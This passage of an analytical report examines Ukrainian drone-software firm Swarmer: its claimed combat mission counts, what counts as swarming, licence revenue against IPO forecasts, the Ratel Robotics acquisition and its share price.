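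It is also unclear whether three drones on one operation count as one mission or three. If Swarmer counts each drone's flight, and drones usually flew in threes, 100,000 missions would be about 33,000 group operations.

The early missions provide little evidence of whether the software can join drones from different makers. Mind's *Lords of the Swarm* reports that Swarmer deliberately limited the system to get it through its first combat test, and that the first version worked with only one type of drone.

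### The Wall Street Journal's account

The best evidence from outside the company is a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes at length. An officer whose unit had used the software more than a hundred times told the Journal that he typically flew three drones and that others had used as many as eight. Ukrainian forces had first used the software about a year earlier, to lay mines. Analysts told the Journal that Ukraine's attacks were the first known routine use of swarms in combat.

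An officer who uses the software is a more reliable source than the company that sells it. His account agrees with Fink's on the size of the groups but fits less well with the total number of missions claimed. Fink counted nearly 50 military units among the users. If each had used the software a hundred times by September 2025, they would have flown 5,000 missions, or 7% of the 70,000 Kupriienko claimed that month. Counting each drone in a group of three separately would raise the figure to 15,000, which is still less than a quarter of his total.

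One unit is a very small sample, and "more than a hundred" could mean 180. Some units may have flown with the software every night. But a gap this large suggests that the officer and the company were counting different things. He was probably counting operations in which drones worked together, while Swarmer was probably counting every flight by a drone running its software, as the prospectus's wording allows.

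Such an operation would ordinarily take nine people, but Swarmer's software cut that to three, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025). An army short of soldiers would value that saving even if swarms never grew beyond three drones.

### Where the figure of 690 comes from

Swarmer designed its software to let one operator control up to 690 drones. *Drone Swarms Go to War* gives this number alongside much smaller ones from actual flights. The published accounts do not describe a flight of 690 drones in combat, in a trial or in simulation.

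| Drones in the group | What the number refers to |
|---|---|
| 3 | Usual combat mission in the officer's unit, 2025 |
| 8 | Largest combat group the officer mentioned, 2025 |
| 8 to 10 | Size that combat groups later reached, according to Fink in 2026 |
| 25 | Completed test, 2025 |
| 100 | Test that Swarmer was preparing, 2025 |
| 690 | Design limit of the software |

DroneXL's *Ukrainian Drone Swarm Startup Swarmer Raises $17.9M In Record Defense Tech Funding* (2025) reports that the test with 25 drones took place without satellite navigation, which makes it more relevant to Ukraine than a flight in easy conditions. It does not show that a swarm of 690 would work. A group of three drones contains three pairs that might collide or need to exchange messages, a group of 25 contains 300, and a group of 690 contains almost 238,000. Engineers can avoid most of this by splitting a large swarm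 into small groups, but then the groups have to coordinate with each other too.

Kupriienko described the ground work as the real limit. A crew that launched one drone every 30 seconds would need almost six hours to launch 690, far longer than a quadcopter's battery lasts. So the army would need many launch sites, each with its own crew.

Researchers controlled 50 drones from one ground station in 2015, and a 2016 demonstration used 100 small drones launched from an F-18 fighter, according to Robert Tollast's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. A decade later, the combat groups Fink described had at most about ten drones. The number of drones a program can control has evidently not been the main obstacle to larger combat groups.

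### Six dollars a mission

Swarmer's revenue over two years was $639,000, or about $6 per mission, while its cheapest listed licence costs $250. Both figures can be right because a bomber that returns to base can fly again on the same licence.

The table shows how many missions each drone would have had to fly if all the revenue came from licences. It also gives an upper limit on losses, since Russian forces cannot have destroyed more licensed drones than existed.

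| Average licence price | Drones licensed | Missions per drone | Highest possible losses per 100 missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 (about the Meta Bureau price) | 3,550 | 28 | 3.6 |
| $250 | 2,560 | 39 | 2.6 |
| $1,000 | 640 | 156 | 0.6 |
| $6,000 | 107 | 940 | 0.1 |

The claim is believable at the low prices. Fink told analysts that the early drones were relatively large, and a heavy bomber that drops its load and flies home can survive dozens of missions. At $6,000 per drone, each drone would have had to fly 940 times, more than once a day for almost two years, which is hardly possible at the front. So if the mission count is right, most users paid very little per drone or nothing.

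Some copies were probably free. Combat use began in April 2024, but Smart Machinery Solutions, the customer behind nearly all the revenue, took its licence only in June. Free copies would lower the number of missions per drone, but two other adjustments would raise it. Part of the revenue was for support, and if that was half, the number at $250 doubles to 78. If Swarmer counted each three-drone operation as one mission, the drones made 300,000 flights, or 117 each at $250 without the support adjustment.

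The count would be very hard to believe if most of the drones were single-use. A first-person-view drone that explodes on its target needs a new licence for each attack, and 100,000 licences at $250 would have brought in $25 million. The missions must therefore have come mainly from reusable drones, or from licences that Swarmer gave away. This makes them limited evidence for how the software would perform on the cheap attack drones and interceptors that the company now hopes to supply, which fly faster and make only one trip.

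A small fleet could have flown all the missions. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) put Ukraine's total for 2024 at about 2.2 million drones of all types, and a single brigade's needs at around 2,500 first-person-view drones a month. At $250 a licence, Swarmer's revenue would cover about as many drones as that brigade needs in one month. One manufacturer could easily have built that many. OSW lists Smart Machinery Solutions among the most notable Ukrainian drone makers to emerge since the invasion.

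### How far swarming has spread in Ukraine

If most of the 100,000 missions had been swarm attacks, Ukrainian forces would have carried out well over a hundred a day in 2025, and people who study the war should have noticed. Most of them describe swarm attacks on a much smaller scale.

When the Journal's story appeared, Tollast said that "even a small level of autonomous teaming would be impressive" (DroneXL, 2025). But in his 2026 commentary he wrote that swarms "have not been used on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields". He thinks current technology is better described as one operator running several platforms, and reserves the word "swarm" for groups that react collectively to new situations. He added that Ukrainian forces have used some of this technology, and that a Ukrainian specialist told him a true combat swarm was "the holy grail".

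Colonel Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, defined swarming more strictly. He told Janes that it means several drones coordinating to strike a target without an operator's involvement, and that software for it exists but "is not combat proven yet". He may have said this before Swarmer's attacks. Even if he said it afterwards, it need not contradict them, because Swarmer's operators approve the target, so its missions would not count under his definition.

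The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, found similar limits in drones with machine learning generally. They can carry out tasks engineers have trained them for, but still need a person to identify targets or adapt them to new conditions. A Swarmer drone that takes over a target when another runs low on battery is coordinating with it, but this is a trained task, far short of a swarm that can handle any situation.

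Artem Veselov complained in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) that "swarm" had become one of the most overused words of the war, since people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Drones that arrive together are a swarm only if they coordinate. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a specialist newsletter, found that defence publications disagreed about how much Ukraine itself used swarms, with some describing tests or isolated cases and others "regular use".

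Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a swarm is a few drones that share information and divide tasks without each having its own pilot, the Journal's report is good evidence that Ukrainian forces have used swarms repeatedly. But definitions do not explain why Tollast saw no use on a meaningful scale. Either he missed tens of thousands of missions, or most of the 100,000 involved little coordination between drones. The officer's account and the wording of the prospectus make the second explanation more likely.

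Other Ukrainian companies were also working on drone swarms. Seven manufacturers demonstrated them at government-backed trials in 2024, according to Khomenko's *Ukraine Showcases Advanced Drone Swarm Technology, Video*. Two years later, the government was still trying to spread a simpler method. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control*, published on 6 November 2026, describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to a chosen area without satellite navigation. The software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator switches between drones with a click and steers each one by hand for the last few minutes.

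The ministry did not name the supplier. The system works more like Swarmer's early missions, in which a pilot took over near the target, than its later ones. The ministry called the Da Vinci Wolves battalion "among the first" to use the method systematically for logistics. This suggests that even the simpler form of group control was not yet routine across the army in late 2026. It does not prove that swarm attacks were rare, because armies may adopt such software later for cargo than for bombing.

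Fink has partly acknowledged that the practice is uneven. He and Westlake wrote that Ukrainian forces had found ways to judge when information is reliable enough to support a mission, but that many of these methods were unique to particular units, systems or types of mission.

### What the count leaves out

The mission total does not show how many missions succeeded, and Swarmer has not published hit rates, drone losses or a comparison with drones that each have their own pilot. The software's value to an army could depend on whether it is shorter of soldiers or drones. In a hypothetical month, a unit using three ordinary bomber drones with nine crew destroys twelve targets and loses two drones. With Swarmer's software, three people destroy nine targets and lose three drones. The software would then more than double the number of targets destroyed per person, from 1.3 to 3, but halve the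 number destroyed per lost drone, from six to three.

A fair test would have the same unit fly similar missions with and without the software, because the best crews may be the first to try new technology. The defence ministry came closer than Swarmer has to measuring results when it reported that the Da Vinci Wolves doubled their cargo deliveries within a month. But it gave no starting number, and the battalion may also have received more drones or had better weather.

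Swarmer has good reason to keep some of this secret, because loss rates could help Russian forces judge which defences work. It has less reason to withhold the share of missions in which two or more drones coordinated, which it could probably calculate from its telemetry. Investors would learn far more from that percentage than from the total number of missions, and publishing it would reveal very little about tactics.

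## Whether contracts have turned into revenue since the listing

In its IPO filing, Swarmer forecast $33.1 million of revenue over the next 12 to 24 months and expected to book 60% of it in 2026, according to Quartr. That comes to about $19.9 million for the year, or 64 times its 2025 revenue. In the first half of 2026 it booked $236,738, just over 1% of the amount expected for the year.

### Commitments and memoranda

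Firm commitments made up $16.3 million of the forecast. The other $16.8 million came from memoranda of understanding (MOUs), in which companies describe what they intend to do together before they negotiate a contract. A drone maker that has signed a contract for 1,000 licences owes Swarmer money once Swarmer delivers them, but one that has signed only an MOU can usually back out without paying.

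According to the June 2026 announcement quoted by Janes, Swarmer's MOU with the drone company Powerus "does not commit either company to any production, procurement, or financial obligation". Swarmer signed it too late to include it in the forecast, and the earlier memoranda may have been more binding. Still, counting those memoranda as expected revenue alongside signed contracts was generous.

Swarmer (2026) warned in June that customers might not exercise or fund their options, and that delivery and acceptance might not happen when the company expected. Swarmer books most licence revenue only at activation, so a short delay can make it miss a yearly forecast even if no customer cancels.

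Excluding the memoranda of understanding and applying the same 60% to the firm commitments gives expected 2026 revenue of about $9.8 million. Swarmer's first-half revenue was 2.4% of that, so the weakness of the memoranda as commitments explains only a small part of the shortfall.

### The first half of 2026

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,325 | $216,413 |
| Revenue a year earlier | $110,704 | $138,206 |
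| Operating expenses | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Net loss | $4.5 million | $7.3 million |
| Cash at the end of the quarter | $23.5 million | $25.3 million |

First-quarter revenue was about $20,000, the price of about 81 licences at $250 each. Swarmer attributed the fall in revenue to its former main customer, whose prepaid services were running out. It had been recording the prepayments as revenue as it provided the services, and almost none were left to record. The direct costs of supplying customers were about $40,000, so the company lost money on its sales even before paying for research and management.

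Second-quarter revenue was more than ten times that of the first quarter and 57% above the same quarter of 2025. But the first quarter was so weak that revenue for the half-year was still 5% lower than a year earlier.

Meanwhile costs grew quickly. Administration and sales cost $5.66 million in the second quarter, about three times as much as research and development, according to *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million*. Some of this came from being newly listed, since a public company needs more lawyers, consultants and accountants than a private start-up. About $1.2 million of the quarter's expenses was pay in stock, which uses no cash. Still, spending so much less on research than on administration and sales is odd for a company whose value depends on staying technically ahead of Auterion.

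Swarmer's operations used $11.1 million of cash in six months, but its bank balance rose by $16 million because investors supplied more than it spent. Share sales to Lucid brought in another $17.9 million by 10 August. Together with the June balance, that makes about $43 million before any spending in July and August, enough for roughly 20 months at the second quarter's rate of cash use. Swarmer can therefore wait for slow customers, though funding the wait by selling shares dilutes its shareholders.

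To meet its forecast, Swarmer would have needed $19.6 million of revenue in the second half, 83 times what it booked in the first. Management does not seem to have issued a new revenue forecast in August, since Quartr's summary of its outlook covers margins and spending plans but has no revenue target. The third-quarter results, published around 10 November, are a fairer test than the first-half figures because they cover the first full quarter after Swarmer's largest contract reached its present size. But that contract is much too small to bring in the $19.6 million by itself, however quickly the customers activate their licences.

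### The SkyKnight licences

Swarmer signed the contract in May with Meta Bureau, which makes the SkyKnight bomber. It originally consisted of $2.86 million in initial fees and a little over $10 million in optional upgrades. On 29 June, Swarmer announced that Progress TRW, a Czech company that works with Meta Bureau on SkyKnight, had taken over licences worth $1.41 million, and that Meta Bureau had raised its own purchase of autonomy licences from $1.38 million to $2.40 million. The initial fees rose to $3.87 million in total.

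The larger autonomy order is encouraging because Swarmer's valuation depends on customers buying more than the basic operating system. But it came less than two months after the original contract, so it probably reflects a change of plan at Meta Bureau more than experience with the software in combat. Progress TRW is not a fully separate customer, because it is buying software for the same bomber, and both companies will need fewer licences if SkyKnight sells badly.

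Very little of the contract had become revenue by the end of June:

| SkyKnight contract, 30 June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| All options exercised | $14.2 million |
| Initial fees | $3.87 million |
| Invoiced | $1.5 million |
| Paid by the customers | $1.4 million |
| Booked as revenue | about $200,000 |

Swarmer had thus booked about 5% of the initial fees as revenue. Of the remaining money it had received, it recorded about $100,000 as deferred revenue and the rest as an advance payment. Both are liabilities because Swarmer still owes the customers something for the money, such as support or software. It can move the money into revenue as it delivers.

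The payments are much better evidence of demand than the revenue figure of $216,413. Customers had paid $1.4 million in one quarter, about four and a half times Swarmer's revenue for all of 2025. In March, DroneXL had doubted whether the company's firm commitments were really firm, but in this case the customer paid promptly and ordered more.

Swarmer still depended on one customer in the second quarter, when SkyKnight supplied more than 90% of its revenue. Smart Machinery Solutions had been just as important before it stopped ordering, and Meta Bureau could also stop once it has enough licences.

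If every initial licence had been activated by December, the contract would have supplied only a fifth of the $19.9 million forecast. Even if every option had also been exercised and delivered, it would have fallen $5.7 million short. Other manufacturers would have had to provide the rest, but Swarmer's announcements over the summer mostly concerned partnerships and tests. In July, for example, it agreed to work with Brightline Interactive on data collection, and Oak Grove Technologies then tested the software on its Chimera drones for potential use by American special forces, according to the news list in *Swarmer Inc (SWMR)*. Such projects may lead to licences later, but they add little revenue in the same year.

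### From software to complete systems

While it waited for licence revenue, Swarmer began moving into hardware. The first step, in May, was a kit for intercepting drones, which it was developing with X-Drone, NORDA Dynamics and Kara Dag Technologies. This was still close to its original business, since Swarmer led the work of integrating several companies' products.

Erik Prince described a broader plan in a June letter to shareholders. He later said, in a statement carried by LB.ua (2026), that the goal was to build a platform for products that had proved themselves on the battlefield. In the IPO prospectus, "platform" had meant software that Swarmer would supply for everyone's drones. In June, Prince was describing a company that collects proven weapons and equipment, which could mean buying the firms that make them.

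On 21 August, Swarmer (2026) announced Prince's company Vectus Air Defense Systems, which plans to sell air defence as a service for critical infrastructure. The owner of a power station, for instance, might pay a regular fee for protection against drones instead of buying interceptors and training a crew. This could suit private owners, who rarely have soldiers to operate them.

Vectus is also supposed to become a customer, but its September agreement is non-binding and schedules yearly orders from the start of production in Poland, so the orders have no fixed dates. For now, they resemble the MOUs in the IPO forecast.

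### The purchase of Ratel Robotics

Swarmer took its largest step on 10 September, when it agreed to buy Ratel Robotics, a Ukrainian company that has made ground robots since 2023. Armies use the robots to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, clear mines and launch drones. Ratel has signed $86 million of contracts in 2026, more than 360 times Swarmer's revenue in the first half of the year.

Ratel's robots accounted for about 37% of the 11 billion hryvnias ($247 million) that Ukraine's defence procurement agency spent on ground robots between 1 January and 18 April 2026, according to Swarmer's announcement of the deal. That share is worth about $91 million, slightly more than Ratel's own total for the year, though differences in timing or exchange rates could explain the gap. Because the two figures are so close, nearly all of Ratel's contracts probably came from this one agency, most of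 them by mid-April. Ratel is in talks with several NATO countries, but until those lead to orders, buying Ratel would add a great deal of revenue and leave Swarmer almost as dependent on a single buyer.

Swarmer would pay half of the $14.4 million in cash and about a fifth of the shares when the deal closes. The rest depends on whether Ratel reaches its three-year targets for revenue and operating income. This protects Swarmer if Ratel's orders fall sharply after an exceptional year.

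The headline price of $224 million is out of date. According to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) investor relations material* (2026), an October document for shareholders put the maximum at $189.4 million because it used a share price of about $32 instead of $38. When the shares fell to about $10 that month, the payment at closing was worth around $18 million, roughly a fifth of Ratel's 2026 contracts. The number of shares is fixed, so Ratel's owners bear the fall in their value. The lower price doesn't reduce the dilution of Swarmer's existing shareholders, because Ratel's sellers will own about a quarter of the combined company if Ratel meets all its targets, whatever the share price.

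Resilience Media lists four direct sellers, including the founder, Taras Ostapchuk, and two men with backgrounds in e-commerce and investing. Ostapchuk would stay on as Ratel's chief executive and report to Alex Fink. That gives him a reason to keep working towards the targets, although he may regret agreeing to take most of the price in Swarmer stock.

Nasdaq requires a shareholder vote when a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing stock for an acquisition. Swarmer would issue about 33%, so it called a meeting for 2 November. The deal also needed approval from Ukraine's competition authority. Around 10 November, Swarmer still described the purchase as pending and was publishing further details. The result of the vote is unclear, but shareholders had probably either approved the new shares or not yet decided, because a rejection would have prevented the deal from going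 ahead on the agreed terms. Swarmer expected to close the deal by the end of the year.

Once the Ratel acquisition closes, Swarmer's accounts will be harder to use as a test of the March share price. A company normally adds an acquired firm's sales to its own only from the closing date. A single good month at Ratel could bring in more than Swarmer has ever earned from software. Total revenue would then jump even if no drone maker bought another licence, and only a separate figure for software would show whether the business that investors valued at $380 million had grown.

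### Whether a manufacturer can stay neutral

In its June announcement about SkyKnight, Swarmer wrote that it "is not a drone manufacturer" and does not depend on any single platform. By November, it intended to start selling complete systems directly and had changed its description of itself from "a drone autonomy software company" to "a defense technology company" (Swarmer, 2026). Based on figures in Channelchek's *Swarmer to Acquire Ratel Robotics for Up to $224 Million*, more than 300 of Swarmer's nearly 500 employees would work at Ratel after the purchase.

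This matters because Swarmer had promised manufacturers that it would not compete with them. To integrate the software, a manufacturer has to share technical details of its machine with Swarmer's engineers, often months before the machine goes on sale, and reveal roughly how many it expects to build. A ground-robot maker would be giving this information to the owner of its largest known rival, then paying that owner for every robot it sold. It might prefer to license from Auterion or write its own software.

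The Ratel purchase is less of a threat to the makers of flying drones. Meta Bureau builds bombers and Ratel builds ground vehicles, so an army is unlikely to buy one instead of the other. Swarmer's revenue so far has come from flying drones, so the purchase endangers a market it had hoped to enter more than the one it already has. The planned air defence systems are a greater danger to its existing relationships. If Swarmer builds a complete system, it has to choose whose interceptor to use, and the manufacturers it leaves out may come to see it as a competitor.

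Google faced a similar problem when it bought the phone maker Motorola Mobility in 2012 while supplying its Android software to Motorola's rivals. Those rivals kept using Android, and Google agreed to sell Motorola less than two years later. But drone makers could leave Swarmer far more easily than phone makers could have left Google. Android was already the standard for most phone makers, and Motorola had only a small share of the market, whereas Swarmer has one large licensing programme and Ratel accounts for more than a third of its main customer's spending.

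Prince says the purchase makes sense because Swarmer can improve Ratel's robots, sell them in more countries and combine them with other proven equipment. Ostapchuk wants ground and air robots to work together with increasing autonomy, so that fewer soldiers have to enter dangerous areas. For example, a ground robot might carry drones close to the front, launch them and then bring back the wounded. Such a system is easier to design when one company controls both the vehicle and the software.

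There is also a good commercial argument for complete systems. Many countries have no drone manufacturers to install Swarmer's software, so their armies need to buy something that already works. Ukrainian equipment appeals to them partly because it is cheap. Demaitre (2026) pointed out in *Swarmer to acquire Ukrainian UGV maker Ratel Robotics for up to $224M* that Ukrainian firms field autonomous systems at a fraction of what Western contractors charge.

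None of these reasons required Swarmer to own Ratel. The board approved the purchase on 4 September, with one director abstaining because they favoured a partnership. A partnership could have put Swarmer's software on Ratel's robots while leaving Swarmer free to work with Ratel's rivals on equal terms, and it would have needed far fewer new shares. But it would not have put Ratel's sales in Swarmer's accounts. Swarmer had forecast $19.9 million of revenue and booked $236,738 by the middle of the year, so gaining those sales must have been part of the attraction, though management has not given this as a reason.

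The board plans to preserve Ratel's brand and give its managers some independence. Swarmer could reassure some rival manufacturers if it also kept their technical data away from Ratel's staff. Manufacturers looking for a completely neutral supplier may not find one in Auterion either, because its drone venture with Airlogix gives it a partial conflict of interest.

The change weakens the original case for a high valuation in another way, because each extra ground robot needs motors, batteries and assembly workers, while an extra software licence costs almost nothing to produce. Even if the combined company sold $86 million of robots a year, investors would be unlikely to value those sales at ten times revenue, a multiple they might pay for fast-growing software.

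### The share price after March

Swarmer's shares stayed near or above their first closing price for most of the spring and summer, then lost about three-quarters of their value between August and October.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the first close of $31 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 March | $36.71 | +18% |
| 28 April | $39.05 | +26% |
| About 13 May | $29.30 | −5% |
| 22 May | $38.86 | +25% |
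| 9 June | $60.32 | +95% |
| 12 August | $39.66 | +28% |
| 13 August | $42.99 | +39% |
| 17 September (sale in an insider filing) | $24.12 | −22% |
| October | about $10 | −68% |

The April price comes from *Swarmer Inc (SWMR)* and the mid-May price from MarketBeat (2026). The shares peaked at $83.30 at some point between the second day of trading and October.

These movements bear almost no relation to revenue. The share price doubled in the four weeks after Swarmer reported its worst quarter, with sales of $20,325, and fell by more than 75% in the eight weeks or so after it reported sales ten times higher. The SkyKnight contract, announced in May, could have contributed to the rise, since investors care more about future sales than past sales. But the contract's initial fees were $2.86 million, while the rise from $29.30 to $60.32 a share added about $380 million to the company's value,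 based on the share count at the IPO.

Press coverage directly linked only one fall in the share price to an event, the after-hours drop in June over the shares registered for Lucid. At the 9 June price, those 3 million shares were worth $181 million, more than ten times what the IPO raised.

The shares rose 8% on 13 August, the day the second-quarter results came out. The results showed a larger loss, but also that SkyKnight customers had paid $1.4 million. The rise could plausibly be a response to the results, although a stock this volatile often moves 8% without any news.

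The causes of the autumn collapse are harder to establish. Investors faced the Ratel announcement, the probable end of the IPO lock-up, and documents of 25 September and 6 October that set out the dilution from the purchase. But the price more than halved again after the insider sale at $24.12, and no bad news about licences had appeared that would explain a fall of that size.

On the October day when the shares traded at about $10, they fell as low as $9.35, their lowest price since the listing. The company was then worth $157 million, still about 530 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. An investor who got shares at the $5 IPO price had doubled their money. Someone who bought at the first trade on Nasdaq had lost about a fifth, and someone who bought at the first day's close had lost more than two-thirds.
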